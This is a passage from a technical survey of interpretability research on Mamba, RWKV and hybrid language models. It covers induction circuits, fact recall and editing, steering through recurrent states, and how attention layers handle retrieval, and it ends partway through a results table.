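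Koren and colleagues also derived how often the simplified model should answer correctly:

p ≈ Φ(√(ND/(F + N)) − √(2 ln V))

Here N is the number of key dimensions, D is the width of the residual stream, F is the number of pairs and V is the vocabulary size. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts its input into a probability. The first term measures how strongly the correct value stands out from the interference, and the second grows with the number of wrong answers that could score higher by chance. With N = 16, D = 64 and V = 1,024, the formula predicts 97% accuracy for 16 pairs, 81% for 32 and 44% for 64.

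Recall should therefore decline gradually as the number of pairs grows, and trained models followed this curve closely. A full Mamba layer did somewhat better than the simplified one but followed a curve of the same shape, once the researchers fitted one constant. They also showed that, for any recurrent model with a fixed-size state, the required state size grows in proportion to the number of pairs and the logarithm of the vocabulary size.

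### The same circuit in a pretrained Mamba

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Universality*, found a similar circuit in a 130-million-parameter Mamba model trained on ordinary text. They used random sequences of the form A B … A and a second version in which another token replaced B. Just before the second A, they replaced the recurrent state of one layer at a time with that layer's state from the second version, leaving the other layers' states unchanged.

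Transplanting the state of layer 17 (out of 24, counting from 0) had by far the largest effect. It lowered the logit of B by 8 to 10, whether the two As were 8 or 128 tokens apart. Layer 20 had an effect of about 1 to 2, and most other layers had almost none. Wang and colleagues then looked for the position where the information entered layer 17's state. Replacing the convolution's output had a large effect only at the token after B, where it lowered the logit by 9 to 17. Replacing the convolution's input at either A or B lowered the logit by at least 8, so the convolution combines both tokens before the layer writes to its state.

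These interventions show that the model depends on a stored combination of A and B. Wang and colleagues conclude that Mamba and transformers use the same algorithm, but they didn't separately test the query that retrieves the pair when A appears again.

They call the one-token delay "off by one" and can't explain it. At the token after B, Mamba's four-token convolution still covers both A and B. Koren and colleagues' circuit uses a two-token convolution to store the pair at B itself, so induction doesn't require the delay. But anyone who looks for the stored pair only at B, where a transformer would have it, may miss it in Mamba. Similarly, the large weight in an implied attention matrix could be in the column for the token after B.

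### Is the short convolution necessary?

In plain linear attention without the convolution, what each token adds to the first layer's state depends only on that token. The state is the sum of these additions, so it doesn't depend on their order. "A 2 C 3" and "A 3 C 2" therefore produce the same state, unless the model receives a separate signal for each token's position. No later layer could recover from that state which value belonged to which key.

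Mamba's state does depend on order, because each token decays what earlier tokens stored by an amount that depends on the later token. Okpekpe and Orvieto trained a one-layer Mamba on a recall task that asked for several values from each text. With a carefully chosen learning rate, it scored 98% without a convolution and 99% with one. This contradicts the near-zero results of Arora and colleagues, who also tried a range of learning rates. Token-dependent decay may make recall possible without a convolution, but that is an inference from the update rule, since Okpekpe and Orvieto didn't trace how the model without a convolution joined keys to values.

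The opposite was true for attention. A one-layer attention model scored 2%, and adding a convolution raised its score to 99%. Applying the convolution to the keys alone was enough, which agrees with the smeared-key experiment.

Boesch and Wee switched the convolution on and off in several kinds of one-layer model that had to recall 32 pairs, keeping the state size fixed. The table shows the percentage of correct answers when all models used the same learning rate.

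| Recurrent layer | Without convolution | With convolution |
|---|---|---|
| Gated DeltaNet | 51.8 | 98.3 |
| RWKV-7 type | 65.3 | 99.2 |
| RWKV-7 type without the removal step | 39.0 | 95.8 |
| Mamba-2, simplified code | 15.1 | 59.2 |

The removal step of the RWKV-7 type made a difference of 26 points without a convolution but only 3 points with one. Much of the apparent advantage of one update rule over another may therefore come from comparing a layer that has a convolution with one that doesn't.

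Boesch and Wee also checked whether the models read the key-value pairs. They shuffled which value belonged to which key and scored the models on the old values. Scores fell to about chance for the models with a convolution, so those models were following the pairs in the text.

When they tuned the learning rate separately for each layer, Gated DeltaNet without a convolution rose to 87.0%, compared with 99.9% with one. Mamba-2 without a convolution never exceeded 17.2%. But their implementation of Mamba-2 learned less well than the official one, which reached 86.7% with a convolution at the shared learning rate and 95.5% after tuning, so their Mamba-2 result is weaker evidence than their Gated DeltaNet result. Together, the experiments suggest that the convolution makes recall much easier to learn, but that some layers can learn it without one.

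A recurrent layer can also perform the first step. Arora and colleagues tested this with a second task, in which a simple grammar generates text with a tree structure. The model has to name a given symbol's parent in the tree, which appears later in the text at a varying distance. A short convolution can't reliably connect a symbol to its parent, because it applies the same weights at every position and covers too few tokens.

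Mamba performed well on this task even without its convolution. At a width of 256, it gave the correct answer a probability of 93.4%, slightly higher than Based's 92.2%. The corruption test showed that, without the convolution, Mamba stored the association at the value token and retrieved it in the second layer, as attention does. The recurrence in the first layer must therefore have carried the symbol's identity to its parent. With the convolution, Mamba did both steps in one layer.

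The test is less clear-cut here than on plain recall because the grammar makes some answers more likely than others, so the models can partly guess the answer after the key has been corrupted. Some of their success also came from memorisation. When Arora and colleagues excluded a fifth of the possible question-answer combinations from training, attention scored 96% on familiar combinations but only 68% on new ones. Mamba also answered some new combinations correctly, though fewer than attention.

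### What this implies for RWKV, Gated DeltaNet and lightning attention

RWKV's token shift mixes each token's input with the previous token's, which is all that the circuit of Koren and colleagues needs. RWKV learns separate mixing weights for keys and values, so a layer could compute its key mainly from the previous token and its value mainly from the current one. That would let a single RWKV layer perform induction. This is an inference from the design, since none of these experiments switched token shift off. In the closest evidence, from Boesch and Wee, an RWKV-7 layer improved from 65.3% to 99.2% with a convolution. They do not list token shift among that layer's components, so the result shows that mixing adjacent tokens helps but doesn't test RWKV's own method. Token shift also covers only two tokens, so if RWKV stores pairs this way, a single layer can't do what Mamba does and join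 A and B one token late.

The evidence for Gated DeltaNet is more direct. Small one-layer models with a convolution recall nearly all of 32 pairs, and the related DeltaNet retrieves the answer within one layer. A single recurrent layer in Qwen3-Next, Qwen3.5 or Olmo Hybrid could therefore contain a complete induction circuit. These experiments don't show that any of these models contains one, because they also have attention layers and were trained on ordinary text.

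The two kinds of layer in a hybrid could also perform induction together. A Gated DeltaNet layer can add information about the previous token to the residual stream, and the next attention layer can use it to find the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. The attention layer would then contain an induction head even though no earlier attention head had attended to the previous token. The one-layer attention models with a convolution show that this is possible, but not that hybrids do it. One could test this by finding an induction head in a hybrid's first attention layer, removing the convolutions in the layers before it, and checking whether the head still attends to the right token.

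Lightning attention has no convolution or token shift, so a single layer is much less likely to perform induction. The weight of an earlier token depends on its own key, its distance and the current query. In the first layer, B therefore receives the same weight whether A or another token came before it. The fixed decay preserves some information about order because earlier tokens have faded more, but later layers would have to use these differences in strength to reconstruct which token followed which.

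A model such as MiniMax-01 could still perform induction across layers. In some lightning heads, the contribution of earlier tokens probably decays very quickly. Under the decay formula for the related TransNormerLLM, head 16 of 64 in a layer halfway up the stack would retain 37% of an item after one token and 14% after two. Its output would be a mixture of the last few tokens, similar to the output of a token shift. A later lightning or softmax attention layer could use this mixture to find the token that followed A. The softmax layers could also perform both steps themselves, as in a transformer. None of the experiments described here included lightning attention, so it is not known which route MiniMax-01 uses.

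## What has been found inside pretrained Mamba and RWKV models?

Pretrained Mamba and RWKV models recall facts, pick out names and respond to steering in ways that often resemble those of transformers. Most of the evidence comes from 2024 and from models with at most 7 billion parameters. Later work has confirmed some of the findings and narrowed others. Among the main studies, only *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (Wang and Reid, 2026) also covers a hybrid, where attention layers could perform these functions instead of the recurrent layers.

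### Where Mamba recalls a fact

Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, used transplants to find where Mamba-2.8b recalls facts. The model completes "Michael Jordan professionally played" with "basketball", or with "soccer" if the prompt names Pelé instead. They ran the model on the Pelé prompt, copied in one activation from the Jordan prompt and measured how far the probability of "basketball" recovered. If that probability is 0.6 on the Jordan prompt and 0.1 on the Pelé prompt, a transplant that raises it to 0.5 has an effect of 0.8, because it restores 0.4 of the 0.5 difference.

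Across 400 facts, transplanting the residual stream had a strong effect at the last token of the subject ("Jordan") in early and middle layers, and at the last token of the prompt in late layers. The effect shifted abruptly from the first position to the second just after layer 46 of 64. Earlier studies had found the same two places in transformers.

The individual components matched those of a transformer less well. In a transformer, the feed-forward networks matter most at the subject and attention matters most at the end of the prompt. Mamba has no separate feed-forward networks. Instead, each layer multiplies the output of its recurrent path by a gate and passes the result through an output matrix. The recurrent path had a strong effect only at the end of the prompt, as attention does, but no component had a strong effect only at the subject. When Sharma and colleagues blocked the routes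 one by one, the recurrent path, the gate and the output matrix all contributed at the subject.

They also tested whether a fixed linear map could extract the answer from the model's representation of the subject. This worked for more than half of the facts in 10 of 26 relations, compared with 11 in Pythia-2.8b, a transformer of the same size.

In a hybrid, attention could fetch information directly from the subject's last token, leaving less for the late recurrent layers to do. The early layers might also differ. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that factual recall in Qwen transformers is concentrated in early attention layers, and *Balancing Knowledge Updates* (2025) reports that attention's contribution peaks within the first five layers of Qwen2.5-7B. Only one of the first five layers in Qwen3.5 is an attention layer. If Qwen3.5 recalls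 facts in the same way, its recurrent layers must do much of the early recall, but neither paper tested a hybrid.

### Editing a fact

Sharma and colleagues then changed facts in Mamba with ROME, a method that other researchers had developed for transformers. ROME treats a weight matrix W as a memory that returns a value v for a key k, so that Wk = v. To make the model answer "England" when asked which country Emmanuel Macron is president of, the method takes these steps:

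1. It records the input to W at the last token of "Emmanuel Macron". This is the key k*.
2. It searches for an output v* that would make the model answer "England".
3. It adds a matrix Δ to W, chosen so that (W + Δ)k* ≈ v*.

Δ is an outer product, like the items that a recurrent layer writes to its state, but it changes the model's weights permanently.

Sharma and colleagues scored each edit on whether the new answer became more likely than the old one, whether it survived rewording, and whether facts about similar subjects stayed the same. They tried 2,000 edits on three matrices in each layer. Edits to any of the three could work in a range of early and middle layers, and edits to the output matrix worked best. Edits to the gate and output matrices did worse after about layer 43, which fits the transplant results.

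A successful edit doesn't show where the model stores a fact. Sharma and colleagues cite earlier work on transformers in which the best places to edit were not the ones that transplants had identified. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) argues, also for transformers, that an edit can succeed at any stage the fact has to pass through. This would explain why edits work in so many of Mamba's layers.

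Jiang and Zhang (2026), in *A Circuit, Not The Circuit*, call for a re-examination of Sharma and colleagues' results because of what they found about Mamba-2's shared gates. But Sharma and colleagues used Mamba-1, which has a gate for each channel, so the warning is more relevant to anyone who repeats the work on a hybrid with Mamba-2 layers. Jiang and Zhang recommend finding the important heads by two different methods and then removing only the heads that one method identifies and the other doesn't. In the 2.7-billion-parameter Mamba-2, the two groups of heads found by only one method both mattered for predicting line breaks. Removing them raised the loss by 6.58 and 1.68 nats more than removing random heads did.

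Sharma and colleagues did not edit any hybrids. Most hybrids also have feed-forward networks, which are the usual target for ROME in transformers, so the recurrent layer's output matrix may not be the best place to edit. If the feed-forward network is a mixture of experts, a reworded question may activate a different expert, which the edit didn't change.

### Which earlier tokens the answer depends on

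In *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow*, Endy, Grosbard and colleagues (2025) tested individual links between tokens by setting chosen entries of the implied attention matrix to zero in nine consecutive layers at a time. This blocked information from passing directly from certain earlier tokens to the last token in those layers. They then measured how the probability of the correct answer changed, using 672 factual prompts that all the models completed correctly. The models included Mamba-1, Mamba-2, GPT-2 and Falcon-Mamba, a 7-billion-parameter model built on Mamba-1.

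| Tokens blocked from the last token | Mamba-1 and Falcon-Mamba | Mamba-2 | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | large drop in late-middle layers | large drop in late-middle layers | large drop in late-middle layers |
| Words that state the relation | matter in late layers | matter in late layers | matter most in early layers |
| First token of the prompt | little effect | little effect | clear drop |
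| The last token itself | strong effect in late layers | little effect | little effect |

Llama 3 and Mistral behaved much like GPT-2, so the differences probably come from the architecture. For reasons that remain unexplained, Mamba-1's probability of the correct answer rose to almost 1 when Endy and colleagues stopped the last token from reading its own entry in the final layers. This happened even for facts on which the model's confidence had been low.

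Blocking the link from the subject in only the slowest-decaying third of channels had nearly the same effect as blocking it in all channels, while blocking it in the fastest-decaying third did almost nothing. This is expected from the update rule, since a fast-decaying channel retains little information about the subject by the end of the prompt.

When Sharma and colleagues tried to block single links, information leaked through the short convolution, which mixes each token into the inputs of the next three. Mamba could often still use the blocked token's information. They therefore replaced a token's input to the recurrent path with an average, which blocked its influence on all later tokens. Blocking the subject this way did the most damage in early layers and again in layers 43 to 48. The late effect agrees with Endy and colleagues' result, which came from a different method. But because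 of the leak, a small effect in Endy and colleagues' test doesn't prove that a token is unimportant.

The studies report different results for the words that state the relation, but they can both be right. Sharma and colleagues found that blocking tokens outside the subject in early-middle layers could halve the probability of the answer. Endy and colleagues found that the relation words mattered only in late layers, but they blocked only the direct link to the last token. The words could influence one another in earlier layers and affect the last token later.

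In a hybrid, information about the subject could reach the last token through attention, the recurrent state or both. An experimenter would have to block each route separately and then both together, since either could compensate for the other. Endy and colleagues didn't test any hybrids.

### How Mamba picks out a name

In indirect object identification, a model must complete a prompt such as "Then Ana, Ben and Carl went to the park. Carl and Ana gave a ball to" with the only name that hasn't been repeated, here "Ben". Researchers have studied this task in detail in transformers. As *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) summarises, transformers have "name mover" heads that attend from the last token mainly to the correct name and copy it, and "negative name mover" heads that lower its logit.

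*Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (Ensign and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) partly explains how a 370-million-parameter Mamba identifies indirect objects. The model has 48 layers and answers about 96% of prompts testing this task correctly. Removing layer 0 or layer 39 hurt its performance the most.

Researchers tested which layers have to move information between tokens by replacing the inputs to every layer's convolution with those from a prompt that had a different answer. They then restored the original inputs one layer at a time, always choosing the layer that helped most, until accuracy reached about 90%. Layer 39 was always restored first, and layers 39 and 15 were in every final set. Layer 0 was in only 18% of the sets, so it seems mostly to process each token on its own.

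Further transplants suggested how layer 39 works:

1. The convolution passes each name one token forward, and the layer writes the name to its state there.
2. The state carries the names to the end of the prompt.
3. At the last token, the layer reads the state and adds information about the answer to the residual stream.

Ensign and Garriga-Alonso also changed which name the model chose. They averaged the input to layer 39's recurrence for each name, then subtracted the average for the current name and added the average for another. The model switched to the new name more than 95% of the time. The averages for the first three names in the prompt were interchangeable, but much less compatible with those for the fourth and fifth. The fourth and fifth names are repeats, so an earlier layer has probably marked them as such. The main part of the circuit still missing is how that layer marks repeats.

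Later studies also found the one-token shift, Wang and colleagues in the induction layer of a smaller Mamba and Arora and colleagues in models trained on artificial recall tasks. The shift complicates Endy and colleagues' results. If Mamba stores information about the subject one token late, blocking the subject's own entries leaves that information in place, while blocking the next word removes it. That word usually belongs to the relation, so some of Mamba's apparent dependence on the relation in late layers may be dependence on the subject.

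A hybrid seems likely to use name mover heads instead of a layer like Mamba's layer 39, because Afendulev and colleagues conclude from tests on hybrids that the recurrent state doesn't act as an addressable memory for retrieval. The recurrent layers could still mark which names are repeated, since Zeng and colleagues found that these layers help determine what attention looks up. Transplants at the names and at the last token could test this, but Ensign and Garriga-Alonso studied only Mamba.

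### Reading predictions and hidden knowledge

Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024), in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, asked whether methods that don't depend on attention patterns also work on Mamba and RWKV. One method they tested was the tuned lens, which shows what the model would predict if it stopped at an intermediate layer. The logit lens passes that layer's residual stream h directly to the output stage. The tuned lens first converts h to Ah + b, where A and b are learned separately for each layer so that the resulting prediction matches the model's final prediction as closely as possible.

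The tuned lens predicted text better than the logit lens at every layer of a 3-billion-parameter RWKV-4 and of Mamba models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, and its predictions improved steadily with depth. Both results match earlier findings on transformers. In Mamba's early layers, the lenses mostly returned the input token, because the model uses the same matrix to embed input tokens and to predict output tokens.

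Both lenses need only a residual stream, which hybrids also have. When Zeng and colleagues truncated Qwen3.5-9B, they were in effect applying a logit lens to a hybrid.

Paulo and colleagues also tested whether a probe could find the right answer inside a model trained to give a wrong one. They made eleven versions of a 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba, each answering one kind of question incorrectly if the prompt mentioned "Bob" and correctly if it mentioned "Alice". They trained probes on the residual stream for easy questions with "Alice" and tested them on hard questions with "Bob". The best type of probe averaged 0.78 on Mamba and 0.75 on a similar transformer, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

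The averages combine very different results across tasks. This probe scored 0.98 on judging sentiment but about 0.5 on modular addition and squaring. On modular addition, Mamba itself scored only 0.59 even when it was supposed to answer correctly, so there may have been little knowledge for the probe to find. Mamba scored 0.77 on squaring, so the probe must have missed something there. The same test could work on a hybrid if the correct answer is as easy to read from its residual stream, but Paulo and colleagues tested only transformers and models without attention.

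### Why steering through the state works

A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. To make one, Paulo and colleagues took the average activation for answers that showed a behaviour, such as a wish to survive, and subtracted the average for answers that didn't. Adding this vector to the residual stream of a 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba changed the probability of a behaviour by at most 0.15, compared with 0.2 in a similar transformer. Steering had little effect on flattery or refusal. The effects in a 7-billion-parameter RWKV-5 were often smaller than in Llama 2, but more consistent across layers.

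They then calculated the same kind of difference from recurrent states and added it to the state, which also changed behaviour in both Mamba and RWKV-5. Steering the state and the residual stream together worked slightly better than steering either alone, but the effects were not additive. In one demonstration, they took the difference between the states for an instruction to write in French and one to write in English. Adding this difference to RWKV-5's state once, just before the response, produced a story in French.

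State steering is possible because a recurrent state has the same size for every prompt. Researchers can therefore average the states from prompts of different lengths and subtract one average from another. KV caches grow with the text, so they can't be averaged this simply.

The change also persists, as a transplanted state does. Suppose someone adds a matrix D to a Mamba-2 state after token s. If the text stays the same, the state at a later token t becomes

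Sₜ + αₛ₊₁ ⋯ αₜ D

and the layer's reading changes by αₛ₊₁ ⋯ αₜ Dqₜ. This is exact because the layer computes its gates, keys and queries from its input, which doesn't depend on its own state. D therefore fades at the same rate as the items already stored, and it has no effect on a query for which Dqₜ is zero.

In Gated DeltaNet and RWKV-7, later tokens can also erase the parts of D that match their keys, so steering may wear off sooner. RWKV-5 has no such removal step. *RWKV-7 "Goose" with Expressive Dynamic State Evolution* (2025) compares RWKV-7's state to an internal scratchpad that the model can edit at every token. RWKV-7 also normalises what each head reads from the state, which limits the effect of making D larger. Paulo and colleagues' results on RWKV-5 therefore don't establish how well state steering works on RWKV-7.

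In *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026) amplified existing activations instead of adding a new direction. They selected activations that varied strongly with Mamba's step size and multiplied them by 2 or 5. This improved performance by an average of 8.27% across seven recurrent models and six benchmarks.

Their evidence that these activations hold factual knowledge is weaker. They report that disturbing the activations raised a Mamba model's perplexity on factual prompts by 394.1%, but that figure is for one relation, the original network of a television programme. The increase ranged from 46% to 475% across the nine relations they list. The method also selected 668 of 768 candidates in the 130-million-parameter Mamba, so it does little to narrow down where facts are stored.

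### Reading and changing the state in Mamba and a hybrid

Paulo and colleagues left out StripedHyena 7B because it contains attention layers. Wang and Reid later tested a hybrid, Nemotron-3.5, along with Mamba-1, Mamba-2 and Mamba-3. They used a Jacobian lens, which measures how small changes in each number of the state affect the final residual stream and averages these effects over 1,000 texts. The lens uses the averages to translate a state into vocabulary words, so researchers don't have to interpret its individual numbers.

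They first looked for concepts that the model needs but the prompt doesn't mention, such as Seattle in a question about the state where the Space Needle stands. They scored each lens from 0 to 1 by how highly it ranked the right concept. On these questions, the lens on Mamba-2's residual stream scored 0.475, the lens on its state scored 0.557, and the two together scored 0.679. "Seattle" dropped out of the residual stream's top 100 words for part of the question but remained the top word in the state of one layer. But in a question about the month whose birthstone is emerald, "May" never entered the state's top 100, and Mamba-2 still answered correctly.

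Wang and Reid also compared the models on three tests. They counted how many words from a long list remained readable from the state. They inserted a concept into the state and checked whether the model named it when asked to report it. They replaced one concept with another in both the state and the residual stream, and checked whether the new concept was among the five most likely next tokens.

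| Model | Listed words readable from the state | Model named the inserted concept | New concept in the top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-1 2.8B | 7.5 | 0 of 99 | 426 of 446 |
| Mamba-2 2.7B | 6.7 | 4 of 99 | 333 of 335 |
| Mamba-3 1.5B | 5.9 | 49 of 101 | 677 of 728 |
| Nemotron-3.5 (hybrid) | 3.1 | 93 of 99 | 621 of 621 |

State steering therefore works in at least one hybrid, but making a model name a concept is easier than making it reason with one. When Wang and Reid edited a model's activations to replace Brazil with Mexico in a question about a country's language, the answer should have changed to Spanish. In Mamba-3, editing the state alone produced the intended answer in 16 of 90 such trials, while editing the state and the residual stream together never did. The models often named the new concept instead of answering the question about it.

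The Nemotron results don't show that the recurrent layers alone produce the effect. Changing a recurrent state alters the residual stream, from which later attention layers compute their keys and values. Part of the effect could therefore pass through the KV cache, which Wang and Reid did not observe. An experimenter could test this by changing the state while restoring the original keys and values in the later attention layers.

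## Do hybrids retrieve only through their attention layers?

When researchers switch off attention in a hybrid, the model can no longer reproduce an item stated earlier in the prompt. The hybrids they have tested therefore need attention for retrieval. Experiments that change only the attention layers can't establish that the recurrent layers contribute nothing, though some researchers have drawn that conclusion from them.

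### In-context learning in Jamba

Some of the earliest evidence came from Jamba's developers. Lieber and colleagues trained an attention model, a Mamba model and a hybrid of the two, each with 1.3 billion parameters and 250 billion training tokens. The Mamba model matched the attention model on most benchmarks but did much worse on three of them.

| Model | IMDB (judging film reviews) | QuAC (questions in a dialogue) | NarrativeQA (questions about stories) |
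|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 84.1 | 27.9 | 45.8 |
| Mamba | 48.8 | 20.2 | 27.7 |
| Hybrid | 90.9 | 26.6 | 43.7 |

Mamba scored about as well as guessing on IMDB. The task requires the answer "Positive" or "Negative", but Mamba often wrote something like "Very Good", "Funny" or "3/10", so the low score doesn't necessarily mean it misjudged the reviews. Because the prompt contained solved examples with the right labels, Lieber and colleagues suspected that Mamba had trouble with in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt.

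They then examined the hybrid's attention weights on a review that it had classified correctly and Mamba had not. The prompt ended with "Sentiment:", and the head they plotted attended from the final colon to the labels of the earlier examples. An induction head would attend to these labels because each one comes right after an earlier colon. They found 12 heads with this pattern across all three attention layers.

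Lieber and colleagues call this "anecdotal evidence", which is fair. They didn't test whether removing the heads would cause the hybrid to start making Mamba's mistakes, and attention weights can't show whether the Mamba layers also carried the labels forward.

### How gather-and-aggregate works

In *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models*, Bick, Xing and Gu (2025) found the heads that retrieval depends on by removing parts of the model. They wanted to explain why recurrent models do worse than transformers on MMLU even when the two match on other tests of knowledge. Each MMLU question lists four possible answers, and the model must give the letter of the correct one, so it has to know the answer and also find its letter in the prompt.

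Suppose the question asks for the largest planet, and the second option is "B. Jupiter". Two kinds of head retrieve the letter:

1. At the line break after each option, a gather head attends to the tokens of that option and writes a summary of them into the residual stream. The line break after "B. Jupiter" then carries information about both the letter and the planet.
2. In a later layer, an aggregate head attends from the end of the prompt to the four line breaks. It gives the most weight to the one that belongs to the correct option, and the model outputs "B".

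Earlier work described similar heads in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter transformer. The scheme resembles two-layer induction, except that a gather head summarises a stretch of text instead of identifying one previous token.

To find these heads in Llama-3.1-8B, a transformer, Bick and colleagues removed layers one by one from the end of the model. Accuracy on MMLU stayed stable until they removed layer 17, when it dropped sharply. They kept the model up to that layer, which left about 4 billion parameters, and switched off all but one head in each of the last two layers. This model still answered 66% of MMLU questions correctly. Removing either remaining head reduced its accuracy to about 25%, the same as guessing.

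The drop is so large partly because the pruning had removed any backups. Bick and colleagues also disabled each of the same two heads in the intact model and tested it on looking up a value in a 20-entry dictionary. Accuracy fell from 85.6% to 76% without the gather head and to 62% without the aggregate head. Disabling ten retrieval heads at once reduced the intact model's MMLU score only from 68.1% to 61.9%, though disabling 20 reduced it to 38.1%.

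Bick and colleagues also report that removing the two heads from the pruned model hardly changed its average score on six tests of knowledge and common sense. But that average was already only 39%, and guessing would give about 33%, so it had little room to fall. Their comparison on the unpruned model, which used science questions from ARC-Challenge in two formats, is more convincing. Disabling 20 retrieval heads lowered accuracy from 54.9% to 47.3% when the test scored each possible answer by its probability, and from 84.3% to 49.3% when the model had to reply in a chat. Both formats used the same questions, so most of the larger drop probably reflects a failure of retrieval, not a loss of knowledge.

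### The same scheme in Mamba, with blurrier weights

Bick and colleagues pruned two purely recurrent models in the same way. Falcon-Mamba-7B uses Mamba-1, and Llamba-8B is a Mamba-2 model trained to imitate Llama-3.1-8B. The table shows the models' MMLU accuracy in percent when they kept both kinds of head in the last two layers, only one kind, or neither. For Falcon-Mamba, the "heads" are four individual channels in each layer.

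| Pruned model | Both | Aggregate only | Gather only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66.3 | 24.4 | 25.6 | 25.6 |
| Llamba-8B | 58.9 | 42.2 | 38.0 | 29.8 |
| Falcon-Mamba-7B | 52.3 | 35.9 | 39.4 | 25.0 |

All three models need both steps to do well. But the Mamba models still score well above chance with only one step, so earlier layers probably do some of what the missing heads would have done.

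These removals show that the heads matter, but not that they gather and aggregate. To test this, Bick and colleagues restricted what the remaining heads could read. Gather heads could read only within each answer option, and aggregate heads could read only the summaries at the ends of the options. In the Mamba models, this meant deleting all other entries of the implied attention matrix. All three models kept the same MMLU accuracy, so the remaining entries were enough. This is stronger evidence than a plot of the matrix, but it covers only the pruned models and one kind of question.

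The plots do show a difference between the architectures. In Llama, the heads' weights concentrate on a few tokens and change abruptly from one token to the next. In the Mamba models, gather heads also read tokens outside the option, and aggregate heads also read tokens next to the summaries, which probably adds noise to the result. Bick and colleagues attribute this spread to the recurrent state, which changes gradually and can't easily separate one stretch of text from the next. They didn't test whether sharpening the weights improves retrieval, so this explanation is an inference. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) notes a related gap in its own tests of recurrent models, where accuracy alone doesn't show whether a model failed to store an item or to read it back.

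Llamba also seems to spread retrieval over more heads than Llama does. Disabling the 30 most important heads lowered Llama-3.1-8B's MMLU score by 29 points but Llamba-8B's by fewer than 3. The smaller Llamba-3B doesn't fit this pattern as well, since disabling only ten heads lowered its score by 10 points.

### Disabling attention heads in Zamba2

Bick and colleagues then tested Zamba2-7B, a hybrid with about six Mamba-2 layers for each attention layer. It has only two sets of attention weights, which it reuses at several depths. They picked nine attention heads that were important for MMLU and set the last row of each head's attention pattern to zero. That row contains the final token's attention weights, so the heads could no longer move information to the final token but could still move it between earlier tokens. They left all the Mamba-2 layers intact.

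MMLU accuracy fell from 64.3% to 34.9%, while the average on the six knowledge tests stayed at 70%. That average had far to fall, so its stability is more informative here than in the pruned Llama. The Mamba-2 layers couldn't replace the missing heads.

Which heads are disabled also matters more than how many. In another experiment, Bick and colleagues ranked Zamba2's attention heads by their importance for dictionary lookups and disabled the top ten. MMLU accuracy fell only from 65.1% to 63.0%, but accuracy on GSM8K, a set of math word problems, fell from 60.5% to 40.1%. The most important heads for one retrieval task are therefore not always the most important for another.

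Bick and colleagues conclude that attention layers do the aggregation in hybrids. The experiment supports this for the heads they disabled, but they never disabled any Mamba-2 heads in Zamba2. Those heads could do the gathering, or help the aggregate heads identify the right option. The model also remained 10 points above chance, and the test doesn't show whether those points came from other attention heads or from the recurrent layers.

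### Putting attention back into a recurrent model

Bick and colleagues also did the reverse, adding attention to a recurrent model. They trained each Mamba-2 layer of a Llamba-8B separately to reproduce the output of the corresponding layer in Llama-3.1-8B, then assembled the layers without training them together. The assembled model scored 64% on the knowledge tests, close to Llama's 69%, but 33% on MMLU, where Llama scored 67%.

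Next, they put back one original Llama layer at a time. Restoring most layers made little difference or lowered the MMLU score, but restoring layer 17 raised it from 33% to 50%. Restoring only the aggregate head from the earlier experiment raised it to 44%, and adding a second head from the same layer brought it to 50%, matching the result for the full layer.

This is good evidence that the missing ability was concentrated in a few heads, but weaker evidence that recurrent layers can't learn to aggregate. The released Llamba-8B, whose layers were trained together, unlike those of the assembled model, scores 60.7% on MMLU without any attention. Much of the assembled model's gap therefore came from how its layers were trained, although the released model still doesn't match Llama.

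### Why small synthetic models gave a different answer

Arora and colleagues found that small Mamba models retrieve an item within a single layer, whereas attention models use two. Bick and colleagues, however, found the same two-step scheme in both architectures. They attribute the contradiction to the choice of models, since Arora and colleagues trained models with up to three layers on artificial tasks, while Bick and colleagues studied large pretrained models on ordinary benchmarks. They say that artificial tasks may reveal mechanisms that don't carry over to real language models, but that such tasks are still useful for testing what an architecture can do.

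But size and training data can't be the whole explanation, because Wang and colleagues found that a Mamba model pretrained on ordinary text performs induction mainly in one layer. The distance between the items may matter more. Mamba's short convolution covers four tokens, which is enough to join a key to the value right next to it, but an answer option in MMLU can be much longer. Mamba also used two layers in Arora and colleagues' tree task after they removed its convolution. If distance is the reason, the two results don't conflict, and the same Mamba model could use one layer for adjacent tokens and two for longer passages. One could test this by giving a single pretrained model answer options of different lengths.

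### Removing all attention from RecurrentGemma and Jamba

*Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval* (Michalak and Abreu, 2025) makes the strongest claim about the division of work. It concludes that hybrids show "complete functional segregation", with retrieval exclusive to attention. The same University of Groningen group had earlier switched off attention in RecurrentGemma-2B, in *Contextual Sparsity as a Tool for Mechanistic Understanding of Retrieval*, and the 2025 paper ext
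ended that test to RecurrentGemma-9B and Jamba-Mini-1.6.

In their test, Michalak and Abreu hid a sentence, the needle, in a collection of essays and asked for it afterwards. The needle was a statement that the best thing to do in San Francisco is to eat a sandwich in Dolores Park on a sunny day. They used 100 prompts of up to 4,096 tokens, with the needle at ten depths, and gave partial credit for parts of the sentence.

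In each attention layer, they kept a certain number of heads with the lowest entropy and set the output of the others to zero. Entropy measures how widely a head spreads its weights. It is zero when a head puts all its weight on one token and 10 bits when it spreads its weight evenly over 1,024 tokens. They chose low-entropy heads on the assumption that focused heads carry the most specific information.

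All three models failed when no attention heads remained. In the main runs, Michalak and Abreu switched the heads off only after the model had read the prompt, so the recurrent states had formed normally, yet they weren't enough to produce the needle. Repeating the whole prompt, which improves retrieval in purely recurrent models, didn't help.

With only five of the 32 heads (about 15%) left in each attention layer, Jamba still found most of the needle. The table combines the paper's results with fuller figures for the same experiments from Michalak's bachelor's thesis, *Exploring Retrieval in Hybrid SSM-Transformers*. GLUE is a set of simpler language tests.

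| Jamba-Mini-1.6 | Needle test | MMLU | GLUE |
|---|---|---|---|
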